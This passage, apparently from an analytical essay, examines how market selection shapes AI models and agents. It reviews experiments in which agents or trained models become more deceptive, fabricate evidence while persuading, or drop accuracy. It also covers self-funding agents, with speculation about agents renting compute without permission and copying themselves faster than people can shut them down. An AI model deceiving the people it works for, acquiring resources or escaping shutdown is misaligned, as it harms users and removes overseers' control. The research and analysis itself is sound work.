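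A developer that uses both kinds of evidence can still choose badly if its test of the trait it cares about is poor. Suppose a developer picks the best of ten candidate models for each release, and users' approval correlates with honesty at −0.3. The next table shows the expected change per release, in standard deviations among the candidates, if the traits are normally distributed and the honesty test is related to approval only through honesty.

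| How the developer chooses | Change in approval | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| By approval alone | +1.54 | −0.46 |
| By approval and a perfect honesty test, weighted equally | +0.91 | +0.91 |
| By approval and an honesty test with a correlation of 0.5 with real honesty | +1.00 | +0.24 |

Adding a good test reverses the decline in honesty but lowers approval somewhat. With the weaker test, honesty barely improves. If the test's correlation with real honesty fell below 0.3, honesty would decline from release to release even though the developer weighted the test and approval equally. Experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a test can become less informative. Once a developer trains a model on examples that closely resemble the test, a good result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

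The outcome also depends on whom the trait harms and whether they notice. If the shoe shop's agent agreed with every customer who demanded a refund, customers would rate it highly, but the shop would spend more on refunds and replace it. The person who pays for a consumer chatbot is often the one who enjoys its agreement, and may notice the harm late or never. Business customers could therefore push a developer's models away from sycophancy while individual users push them toward it.

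The published cases probably make correction look more common than it is. OpenAI could describe the flawed GPT-4o update, and Anthropic the blackmail, only because each company had noticed the problem. A developer that launched a model with a subtle flaw, saw good ratings and never noticed the flaw would have nothing to report. Usage data avoid this bias because they cover both successful and unsuccessful models, but they don't measure honesty or sycophancy. To find out which interpretation is closer to the truth, researchers would need to test many successive models from several developers for the same unwanted trait, using tests that the developers had not trained on. They would then need to compare the results with how widely people used each model.

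## Experiments that put AI agents under market selection

Researchers can rarely tell from usage records whether buyers caused a change in AI models, because developers redesign the models at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can fix what the market pays for, decide where new variants come from and record each agent's ancestry. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using agents that, much like Alchian's firms, went bankrupt when they lost money.

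### Two markets for arithmetic

In each run, 20 agents answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens. The other charged one unit for each token they wrote and had no fine for wrong answers.

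An agent left the market when its balance fell below zero. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Sonnet 4.6 rewrote that survivor's instructions to make a new agent. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model knew how the market paid agents. The agents also had no memory and never learned whether an answer was right, so none could have been trying to earn more.

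An agent in the first market had to get 80% of its answers right to break even. At the starting average accuracy of 37%, it lost 215 units a round and would last about five rounds. In the second market, it had to answer in 100 tokens or fewer, and the starting average was 309 tokens.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no payments, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of random survivors. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

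| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left (of 20) | Final share of largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

By the last rounds, agents in the first market had instructions to work step by step and check their calculations. Instructions in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", but the average agent there was still losing 60 units a round at the end. As Alchian argued, selection can favor variants that merely do less badly than their competitors.

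### Separating selection from biased rewriting

The neutral condition addresses a problem that an earlier experiment left open. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one player gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. After each of ten generations, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Average resources grew over the generations when agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although two of the five Claude runs produced little cooperation. Agents running on GPT-4o became less generous.

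Selection could explain the rise in generosity if generous agents did better and survived. But Claude might also tend to write strategies that are more generous than the ones it reads. In Claude's best run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while in GPT-4o's best run they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they had not ruled out this second explanation. Nettle's simulation of singers raises the same difficulty, because their songs became simpler with or without selection for simplicity.

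When a program removes agents at random, no trait helps an agent survive, so any consistent trend must come from the rewriting. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points. The rise was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests, but it may well be real, since there were only ten runs. Rewriting seems to make instructions more elaborate, which would tend to produce longer and more accurate answers.

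Some of the improvement from 37% to 94% may therefore have nothing to do with selection. The gap between 94% and the neutral condition's 67%, which is statistically significant, is a better measure of selection's effect. If anything, it understates that effect, because rewriting had fewer chances to raise accuracy in the market with fines, where only 0.74 agents were replaced per round, compared with two in the neutral condition.

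In the token market, any bias in the rewriting pushed accuracy in the opposite direction from selection. Accuracy ended 27 points below its starting level but 57 points below the neutral condition, so the before-and-after comparison probably understates the effect of charging for tokens.

Selection also left very little variety in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. Chance alone also removed many lineages, about 13 of 20 in the neutral condition.

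### Why accuracy fell when it had no price

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was correlated with token use. Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking, so its main way to work through long multiplications was to write out the steps, and each step used tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so selection had not created the correlation.

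The selection term of the Price equation shows how a market can change a trait that it doesn't price. Suppose the number of copies an agent leaves, w, falls by b for each extra token it writes and depends on nothing else. The effect of selection on average accuracy is then

Δ(accuracy) = −b × Cov(tokens, accuracy) / w̄.

Suppose four agents write 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and have accuracies of 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%. If they leave 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 copies, average length falls from 250 tokens to 200, and average accuracy falls from 45% to 33%. If length and accuracy were uncorrelated, average accuracy would stay at 45%.

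Pilgrim and colleagues found clear evidence of this effect in only one direction. Token use rose in the market with fines, but not significantly more than in the neutral condition, so selection for accuracy may not have caused the rise.

The experiment supports the mechanism behind Müller and colleagues' warning about breeding AI for cognitive capacity, but it gives no evidence that more capable AI is harder to control. A correlation can also disappear when the design changes. With a calculator, for instance, the agents could have given short, correct answers.

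The token market was unusual because it never stopped paying for wrong answers. In the last round, agents in the market with fines wrote 283 more tokens than those in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often, so each additional correct answer took about 337 extra tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, that is about half a cent. A shop that lost more than that on each wrong answer, and noticed, would do better with the more accurate agents. Pilgrim and colleagues agree that poor performers are less likely to succeed where someone verifies their work, but point out that in some areas nobody can or does.

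The researchers tested only one model and one kind of task, and chose some settings after a pilot. The result shows that selection on instructions can greatly change agents' behavior, but the size of the change may differ in other markets.

### Training models to win over an audience

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets kept the same underlying model throughout. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead trained the models to win approval from an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each task, they instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

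The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. The table shows results from a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. A model no more persuasive than the original would win 50% of the time.

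| Task and model | Contests won against the original model | Problem measured | Messages with the problem, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% |
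| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% to 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but most of the absolute changes are small. Llama's 14% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand, and its social media posts became more accurate. "Disinformation" is a strong word for what they measured, since they only checked whether a message contained a number or other quantitative claim missing from its source. In one post, for example, a death toll of at least 78 became 80.

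Some of the increases depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%.

El and Zou also had no neutral condition, because they compared the trained models with the originals but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Training a model on its own writing might change how often it exaggerates, whatever the audience prefers. A comparison with models trained on random messages would show how much of the change came from selection for approval.

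The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. In a test, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%). The statistical test treated every choice as independent, although each participant made about 24, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears. Participants also never received the products, so they had no chance to discover that a description was wrong.

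### Stronger rewards for persuasion

A later experiment found much larger increases in dishonesty. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a claim that wasn't on the list counted as a fabrication. Another model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of the prosecutor's three arguments. The prosecutor's reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

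With a juror who began at 10%, training increased the average change from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also fabricated more when they tried to persuade people to view a house or follow nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

Wei and colleagues then measured how each of 42 persuasion strategies related to the juror's final belief in 8,800 conversations, allowing for differences between cases and set-ups. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change its mind were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, but logical argument was also associated with success. A reward for persuasion therefore favors both honest and dishonest methods, and training can settle on whichever the model discovers first.

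Better knowledge of the rules did little to stop the models from using unacceptable strategies. Telling the models which strategies were unacceptable made them use those strategies less at first, but the effect faded during training. Models trained to recognize fabrications learned to do so almost perfectly, but they still used unacceptable strategies about as often as before.

Penalties worked better. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each unacceptable strategy, its use fell by more than half, though the models also improved less at persuasion. The best compromise came from combining penalties with instructions and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model. However, the same model assigned the penalties and measured the results, so some of the improvement could reflect dishonesty that it failed to detect.

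### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that revised their own instructions after competing for a contract. In one of its 50 scenarios, a client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could build it for $3,500 but needed 21 days. The other could finish in 10 days but charged at least $6,500. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only the bidders' statements. The study also used GPT-4o to check those statements against the bidders' true abilities.

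Ying and colleagues tested agents built on six models. After a session, an agent learned whether it had won, reflected on its performance and rewrote its instructions. When nobody had told the agents they could lie, their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the proportion of sessions in which they made at least one false claim rose from 84–94% to 90–98%.

Deception was therefore nearly universal before any agent had rewritten anything. It then became more frequent. GPT-5, for example, went from making false claims in 64% of its turns to 78%. But its win rate rose much more, from 6% to 48%, and clearer or better targeted proposals might explain much of that increase. The scenarios also put honest bidders at a disadvantage. In the website example, an honest bidder would have had to admit that it couldn't meet the client's terms.

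Gemini 2.5 Pro's success in a smaller test by Ying and colleagues doesn't show whether honest agents could compete. They advised some agents in this ten-scenario test to win without lying, and Gemini then won every contract, which they take as a sign that honesty needs more elaborate rhetoric. But by their own measure, Gemini and Kimi made over five false claims per session after this advice, compared with about 3.7 for agents that had received no such advice. The agents' original instructions in this test also permitted lying.

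Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, a rare alternative can't spread. Testing that would require introducing a few honest agents into a deceptive population and seeing whether they left more successors than the deceptive agents did. In this experiment, each agent rewrote its instructions once, and no agent disappeared or copied another. The process was more like a shop owner revising a sales script after losing a customer than like selection among agents.

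### Agents that pay one another

In Qi, Su and colleagues' *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents paid each other, whereas Pilgrim and colleagues' agents competed without trading. Each agent in *Economy of Minds* had to pay a regular rent and could do only part of a task, such as planning a solution or checking it. At each step, the agents whose instructions applied to the situation entered an auction, and the highest bidder acted. It paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it and kept any reward for finishing the task.

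Suppose a planner bids 3 for its turn, an executor then bids 5, and the executor earns 10 for a correct answer. The executor makes a profit of 5. The planner makes 2, because it paid 3 and received 5 from the executor. An agent can therefore profit from work that helps the next agent, even if it never earns the final reward. Agents with negative balances left the market, and their replacements had rewritten instructions meant to correct the failure. Rich agents also produced altered copies of themselves.

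On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents built on Llama-3.1-8B started at 15.9% accuracy and reached 57.0% in its best run. The average run reached 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single agent on the same model that could attempt the whole problem. On financial research, the population averaged 52.5%, compared with 45% for a single agent with all the tools.

Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered for financial research. Average accuracy fell to 48% without auctions, 33.5% without copies of successful agents and 26% without the new agents that replaced bankrupt ones. Replacing bankrupt agents thus contributed at least as much as copying successful ones. This replacement step combines bankruptcy with designed variation, so the overall improvement does not measure selection alone.

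Bankruptcy can remove firms even if no firm inherits another's traits. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms run by language models set prices for the same product over 365 simulated days. Firms run by some models fell into ruinous price competition more easily than firms run by others. The experiment tests which pricing habits survive, as in Alchian's argument, but a good habit can spread only if new firms copy it or the firm that has it expands.

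### Customers who stay with what they know

Selection can also work through customers' habits. In Kim, Salemi and colleagues' *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), ten simulated users chose among AI models to answer factual questions. A correct answer made a user more likely to choose the same model again, though users occasionally experimented. Six models competed for 100 steps, then a seventh joined for another 100.

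On an ordinary test using the same questions, Qwen3 scored highest with 60, and Kimi K2.5 came second with 43. Against the same six rivals, Qwen3 received 57.8% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it competed from the start, but 36.0% when it entered late. Part of this gap is the time users needed to try the newcomer. But a better model can evidently lose a lot of use by entering late, even if nothing prevents users from switching.

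Market concentration, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, also rose after each late entry, from 1,941 to 2,430 with Qwen3 and from 3,177 to 3,789 with DeepSeek V3.2. Kim, Salemi and colleagues compare each model's share of use with a "fair" share proportional to its test score. I doubt this is the right standard, because a customer who only wants correct answers should use the best model every time. High concentration can mean that users have learned which model is best. DeepSeek V3.2 got 12.0% as a late entrant, close to its "fair" share of 13.2%, which is weak evidence that the market shut it out.

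### How closely the experiments resemble real markets

The experiments differ in what removes a variant, where new variants come from and what they inherit.

| Experiment | What gets removed | Source of new variants | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Bankrupt agents | Rewriting by a model that doesn't know the payment rule | Instructions of profitable agents |
| Qi and colleagues | Bankrupt agents | Altered copies of rich agents and repairs of bankrupt ones | Instructions |
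| Vallinder and Hughes | The poorer half of each generation | New agents that try to improve on survivors' strategies | Written strategies |
| Ying and colleagues | Nothing except an agent's old instructions | The agent's own revision after a result | Its revised instructions |
| El and Zou | Messages that the audience rejects | Two attempts by the same model | The model's weights |
| Wei and colleagues | No agents, but training weakens less persuasive behavior | Repeated attempts by the same model | The model's weights |
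| Kim, Salemi and colleagues | Nothing | A new model that enters halfway | Users' preferences |

Pilgrim and colleagues' markets most closely match the old argument about firms, because agents lose money and disappear without anyone judging them, and new variants are generated almost blindly. But their program copied the most profitable agents and gave every newcomer fresh capital, whereas a firm entering a real market has to find out what works and persuade someone to fund it. Qi and colleagues' system has bankruptcy and payments between businesses, but its repairs are more like a developer's fixes to a faulty product.

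The other experiments are closer to commercial choice. El and Zou, like Wei and colleagues, trained models on what an audience responded to, as OpenAI did when it used thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o. The agents in Ying and colleagues' experiment revised their own instructions, as a shop might revise its agent's instructions. Vallinder and Hughes compare the generations in their experiment to the points when users replace agents that do worse than others. In the experiment by Kim, Salemi and colleagues, users behave like customers choosing among finished models.

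These differences affect how easily a bad trait can spread. Inaccurate agents survived in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market because they were never charged for mistakes. A real shop could change the payment rule once customers complained. In El and Zou's experiment, and in Wei and colleagues' before they added penalties, the audience rewarded misleading messages. A shop that relied on the same audience to judge its agent might receive no complaints to act on.

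### Changed habits and consistent goals

None of these experiments shows that selection gives agents a unified goal. In the token market, the population increasingly behaved as if it were trying to save money, but no agent in it had any information about money. If the payment rule had changed to a fine for wrong answers, an agent instructed not to show its work would have kept giving short answers until it went bankrupt. An agent that pursued profit would have changed its behavior once it learned of the new rule.

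Some of the changed behavior appeared outside the original task. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors fabricated more when selling houses. In Ying and colleagues' smaller test, agents that had received advice to deceive in one bidding scenario also did well in nine others. These are stronger results than a change on one kind of arithmetic problem, but every new task involved persuading someone. A model could learn to make things up whenever it has to persuade, without having any aim that connects this habit to how it writes code or answers a question about a late parcel.

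Habits learned in this way also need not be coherent in Grace's sense. An agent that gives up 300 tokens for a correct answer in one task but refuses to give up ten in another may have learned two separate habits that both happened to be profitable. To test whether selection makes such trade-offs more consistent, researchers could develop agents in one market, give them several unrelated tasks and check whether they trade off accuracy, money and time at similar rates across them. They would also need agents from a neutral condition for comparison, since rewriting or further training might make agents more consistent without selection.

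## Whether the model, the deployed agent or the firm is selected

In the arithmetic markets that Pilgrim and colleagues set up, an agent that went bankrupt was removed entirely, but its replacement inherited only the written instructions of a more profitable agent, and the underlying model never changed. The unit a market removes can therefore differ from the unit it copies, and biologists have separate names for the two.

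### What gets copied and what meets the environment

Fast deer escape predators more often than slow ones and leave more fawns, which also tend to be fast. Predators chase whole deer, but deer pass on genes, not copies of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) traces how biologists and philosophers separated these roles. Lewontin's 1970 paper compared how effectively selection at different levels causes evolutionary change. Richard Dawkins later called things that get copied replicators, and in 1980 the philosopher David Hull pointed out that Dawkins had given them two roles. In Hull's terms, a replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure directly. An interactor, such as a deer, meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success or failure determines which replicators become more common.

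Nelson and Winter compared a firm's routines to genes, and Hodgson and Knudsen added that the firm is their interactor, the unit that deals with its environment as a whole. Customers and creditors deal with a whole shop, so when it closes, it stops using its good routines along with its bad ones.

Hodgson and Knudsen also take a definition of copying from Godfrey-Smith, which requires the copy to resemble its source because the source helped to produce it. Robert Aunger's definition adds that one thing must become two. The shoe shop copies its agent's instructions if it pastes them into a second agent. Moving its only set to a new model preserves the instructions but does not meet Aunger's condition, because there is still only one set.

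AI models can inherit traits in ways that resemble either genetic inheritance or the spread of habits. People acquire habits by imitating others, and the learner's brain need not resemble the teacher's. The learner may also pick up unrelated behavior. Distillation is similar, because the student model and its teacher can have entirely different weights. Downloading a model's weights is more like inheriting genes, because it copies the internal structure, including the causes of traits that nobody has noticed.

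### Models, agents and amounts of computing power

Dalla Riva treats whole trained models as the organisms in AI evolution. Training a model corresponds to an organism's development, while fine-tuning, distilling or building a successor corresponds to reproduction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same division, comparing training to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. By this standard, El and Zou's experiment on persuasion changed how two models developed but did not select among models.

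The division matters because training and selection can reward different things. Writing correct code may have little effect on how well a model predicts the next word, but it strongly affects the customer choices and benchmark scores that determine which models developers build on. Selection among lineages could therefore strengthen an ability that training on text had left weak.

Dalla Riva tested the theory on populations of tiny models and found weak but persistent selection toward lower error. Dalla Riva acknowledges that the theory's assumptions fit such populations better than they fit commercial markets. Borrowing designs from other lineages mostly speeds up the search. But the theory can fail if tasks change quickly, if a model's success depends heavily on its rivals, or if engineers change the goal they are working toward. At least the first two apply to commercial models.

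Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, doubts that today's AI reproduces. Developers retrain and update large language models, so improvements accumulate, but Rainey describes this as persistence without descent. Aunger's requirement that one thing become two helps explain why Rainey and Dalla Riva disagree. The fine-tuned models on Hugging Face exist alongside their parents and can have descendants of their own, so Dalla Riva's description fits them well. A developer that replaces each model with a single successor is closer to Rainey's description, and resembles an old firm that keeps changing its methods.

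Other researchers count different things. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) counts each fixed amount of computing power as one individual, so a large model counts as several. If the shoe shop switched from a model that needed four units to a model that needed only one, the AI population would shrink by three, although the shop would still have one agent. This sensibly measures how much AI exists but is a poor way to find out which agents shops prefer. *From Firms to Computation* treats agents as evolutionary units inside firms, and Lo and Zhao allow inherited behavior to belong to either an AI model or an agent's configuration. Selection can act on all of these at once, so evidence that it acts on one doesn't show that it acts on the others.

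### Three events at the shoe shop

The shoe shop might change its agent's model, rewrite the agent's instructions or go bankrupt. Each event removes something different.

| Event | What disappears | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The shop moves its agent to another model | The old combination of model and instructions, and one customer's use of the old model | The instructions, tools and notes, and the old model in other businesses |
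| The shop rewrites the instructions | The old wording, unless another agent still uses it | The model, the tools, the notes and any unchanged instructions |
| The shop goes bankrupt | The shop and usually its agent | The model, any instructions that others have copied, and routines that employees take to new jobs |

If the old model had 10,000 business customers, losing the shoe shop would cost it a ten-thousandth of them. The effect on the agent could be much larger, since instructions that worked well with one model may work badly with another. Suppose the shop's agent resolves the following proportions of complaints:

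| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 80% | 70% |
| New instructions | 72% | 85% |

Changing only the model or only the instructions makes the agent worse, but changing both makes it better. Customers deal with the whole agent, so the agent is the interactor here, and the shop cannot use a single result to judge its parts separately. Shops that discover that the model and instructions depend on each other may start to copy them as a pair. Biologists have a similar difficulty judging genes separately when those genes are usually inherited together.

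Rewriting the instructions involves selection if the shop tests several versions and keeps the best. If it only corrects a line after a complaint, the change belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

Bankruptcies among the businesses that use them have very little effect on which models survive, because developers retire models long before the bankruptcies would make much difference. Suppose 10% of shops close each year, but a bad model raises this to 11% among the shops that use it. Over 485 days, the median service life of Anthropic's retired models, the extra closures would reduce the bad model's customers by only about 1.5% relative to a better rival's.

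A shop's way of choosing agents may last much longer than any of its models. One shop might run a long trial and call customers afterward, while another always buys the cheapest agent without testing it. The second shop could repeat its mistake with every new model until it went out of business. Such a routine meets Winter's condition that successful behavior must persist. The old argument about selection among firms may therefore apply to how firms choose agents, even though agents are replaced too quickly for it to apply to them directly.

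### Opposite effects within and between firms

A trait can spread inside every firm and still become rarer across the market. Suppose firms A and B each run four agents with equal workloads. Some agents cut corners by closing complaints before solving them. They look productive, so managers give them a larger share of the work, but they also drive customers away. In firm A, where three agents cut corners, each corner-cutter's workload stays the same and the other agent's falls by 20%. In firm B, where only one agent cuts corners, its workload grows by 60% and each of the other agents' workloads grows by 40%.

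| | Corner-cutters' work | Other agents' work | Corner-cutters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 3 to 3.0 | 1 to 0.8 | 75% to 79% |
| Firm B | 1 to 1.6 | 3 to 4.2 | 25% to 28% |
| Both firms | 4 to 4.6 | 4 to 5.0 | 50% to 48% |

Corner-cutters gain share in both firms but lose it overall, because firm B grows by 45% while firm A shrinks by 5%. The Price equation can separate these effects. For firms of equal size, it becomes

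Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) / w̄ + E(Cov within each firm) / w̄

where W is a firm's average growth factor, Z is its share of corner-cutters and w̄ is the average growth factor of all eight agents. Here this gives

−0.0625 / 1.2 + 0.0375 / 1.2 ≈ −0.052 + 0.031 = −0.021.

Selection between the firms lowers the share of corner-cutters by 5.2 percentage points, while selection within them raises it by 3.1.

This protection against corner-cutting may not last. If the growth factors stayed the same, the corner-cutters' share would fall to about 44% after four rounds, then rise and pass 50% in the eighth. By then firm B would have nearly all the work, so selection between firms would have little effect, while the corner-cutters' share within firm B would still be growing.

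Rapid replacement of agents makes the problem worse. Suppose the ratio of corner-cutters to other agents rises by only 2% a week in each firm. After a year, corner-cutters' share would rise from 75% to 89% in firm A and from 25% to 48% in firm B. To keep their overall share across both firms at 50%, firm B would have to end the year about 23 times as large as firm A. Competition between firms could rarely change their relative sizes that quickly.

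Selection between groups can overcome selection within them if the selection between groups is strong and frequent enough. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with 60 small communities of red and green bacteria, in which the green ones grew faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half of the communities and used samples from each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, green bacteria took over. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both colors persisted through all 35 rounds. Each new community started from only about 100 cells, so the mix of colors kept varying by chance between communities, which gave the researchers differences to select.

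Selection among firms is much weaker than in the experiment, since only about a tenth of firms close each year. A chain of shoe shops could come closer to the experiment by judging each branch's agents as a team, based on how many customers returned, and giving new branches copies of the best team. This would select against agents that succeed in ways that harm their branch.

Firm A might have declined because firm B sells better shoes, so the split in the two-firm example doesn't prove that corner-cutting caused the decline. The Price equation can also show a difference between groups when group membership has no effect. If corner-cutters grew by 1.2 and other agents by 1.0 in every firm, the equation would attribute a quarter of the change to selection between firms, only because firm A has more corner-cutters. Contextual analysis avoids this error by separately estimating the effects of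 an agent's own behavior and its firm's composition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that neither method separates the causes correctly in every case.

### Businesses that reproduce with their AI

Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily have offspring that resemble them. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that portable AI could change this. If an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to a new place and recruit people to work with it. Competition might then favor the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successful new businesses. Rainey expects these businesses to hire and keep employees who comply with the AI's routines.

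Franchises already copy much of a business through manuals and training, so AI might only make the copying more exact. The shoe shop's owner could sell a package containing the agent, the refund policy and the staff training, and each buyer could open a similar shop. The package would be the replicator, and the new shops would be its interactors. This would be closer to Alchian's picture of firms than today's market for agents is. But buyers could still change the model or rewrite the instructions, making the shops less alike.

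Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged to form the first complex cell. People would supply reproduction and energy, while AI handled information. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes this possibility as speculative. In Rainey's 2023 version, children would receive AI devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices, so that selection could act on the human and the AI together.

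The rapid replacement of AI models is a problem for this idea. If each model lasted as long as the median retired Anthropic model, about 19 would succeed one another in a 25-year human generation. Children might inherit their parents' data and settings, but probably not a working model. Inheritance across human generations is also far too slow to explain which commercial agents spread over the next few years.

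### Who keeps the earnings

Firms can also keep the money they make, while agents usually keep none of theirs. A firm can use its surplus to survive a bad year or, like the firms in Blume and Easley's model, to expand. When the shoe shop's agent saves money on refunds, the savings go to the shop, which pays part of them to the developer.

Suppose two agents each earn a shop $1,000 a month after costs, but one secretly keeps $200 of it. The shop receives only $800 from that agent and is more likely to replace it. Similarly, dairy farmers breed from cows that give a lot of milk, so a cow that held back a fifth of her milk would have fewer descendants. Selection by buyers favors agents that produce a surplus for other people, so it does not generally favor agents that accumulate money for themselves.

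The result could be different if the agent could spend the $200. If running a copy of itself cost $100 a month and it could rent a computer without the shop's permission, the money would pay for two more copies for a month. Keeping money would then help the agent spread, even if the shop stopped using the original.

Earnings can also help a lineage whose agents own nothing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* notes that revenue from a family of models can finance more computing power for that family. But the developer decides whether to spend it that way, and could use the profits from an old model to build a very different one. This process favors models that earn money for their developers, not necessarily models that try to acquire money.

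### Agents that pay their own costs

An agent that had to pay its own bills would be much more like a firm. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), its expected revenue would have to cover the cost of running its model, using tools, renting computers, making payments and recovering from mistakes. Even then, its hosting company could switch it off, so to survive, the agent would have to start copies elsewhere faster than people shut them down.

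Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. One agent they mention published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. It would have lost money if each post cost more than that to write and publish.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to build agents that earned enough to support themselves. They ran six agents with lasting memories and internet access, and treated running out of money as death. None did earn enough before the $600 starting balance ran out, so the researchers kept the agents going with an allowance of $15 a day. On the 85th day, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had compiled, which was the first income any of them had earned without an assigned task.

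Because Masumori and colleagues rescued the agents, the market selected none of them. The researchers also created accounts for the agents and repaired failures. They attribute the low earnings partly to websites that require phone numbers and other proof that a user is human. The experiment also can't show that financial pressure creates a drive to survive. The software's default instructions prohibited the agents from pursuing self-preservation or acquiring resources, and the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new instructions from behavior that emerged by itself.

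*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes agents that needed energy to keep operating in a simulated world. The agents produced and exchanged resources without any economic instructions. This suggests that scarcity can change what an agent does, but it doesn't show that agents that save or trade well displace the others.

Spore.fun, a project launched in December 2024, came closer to real selection. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project's agents. Each agent issued a cryptocurrency token and paid for computing power out of the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could reproduce, passing on its settings with random changes. Under the rules, an agent that missed this target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations, but by May 2025 only the original was still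 running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

These agents had their own money, offspring and a form of bankruptcy, so they resemble Alchian's firms more closely than ordinary commercial agents do. But their income came from people speculating on tokens, and Hu and Rong found that public excitement could matter more than anything in an agent's settings. Automated traders also bought up new agents' tokens as soon as they appeared. The developers responded by changing how agents launched their tokens, so people were still redesigning the agents to save them. The developers could also switch any agent off, and the social network X could suspend the accounts agents used to attract buyers. The project can't show which inherited traits helped an agent survive, because there were so few descendants and so much outside interference.

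If agents become able to support themselves, much will depend on who owns their wallets. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each agent keeps its own earnings, all copies share a wallet that the developer can empty, or each agent keeps a reserve and pays the developer part of any surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have more reason to create agents that pay them.

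Selection could later favor agents that keep their money instead, as it does among firms. If an independent agent reinvested all of a 10% monthly surplus in copies of itself, while another gave half of the same surplus to its developer and reinvested the rest, the first agent's lineage would be about ten times its original size after two years and the second's about three times. This would require agents that reliably made a profit and could buy computing power without anyone's approval. The agents in OpenLife did not reliably make a profit, and those on Spore.fun depended on people who could stop them at any time.
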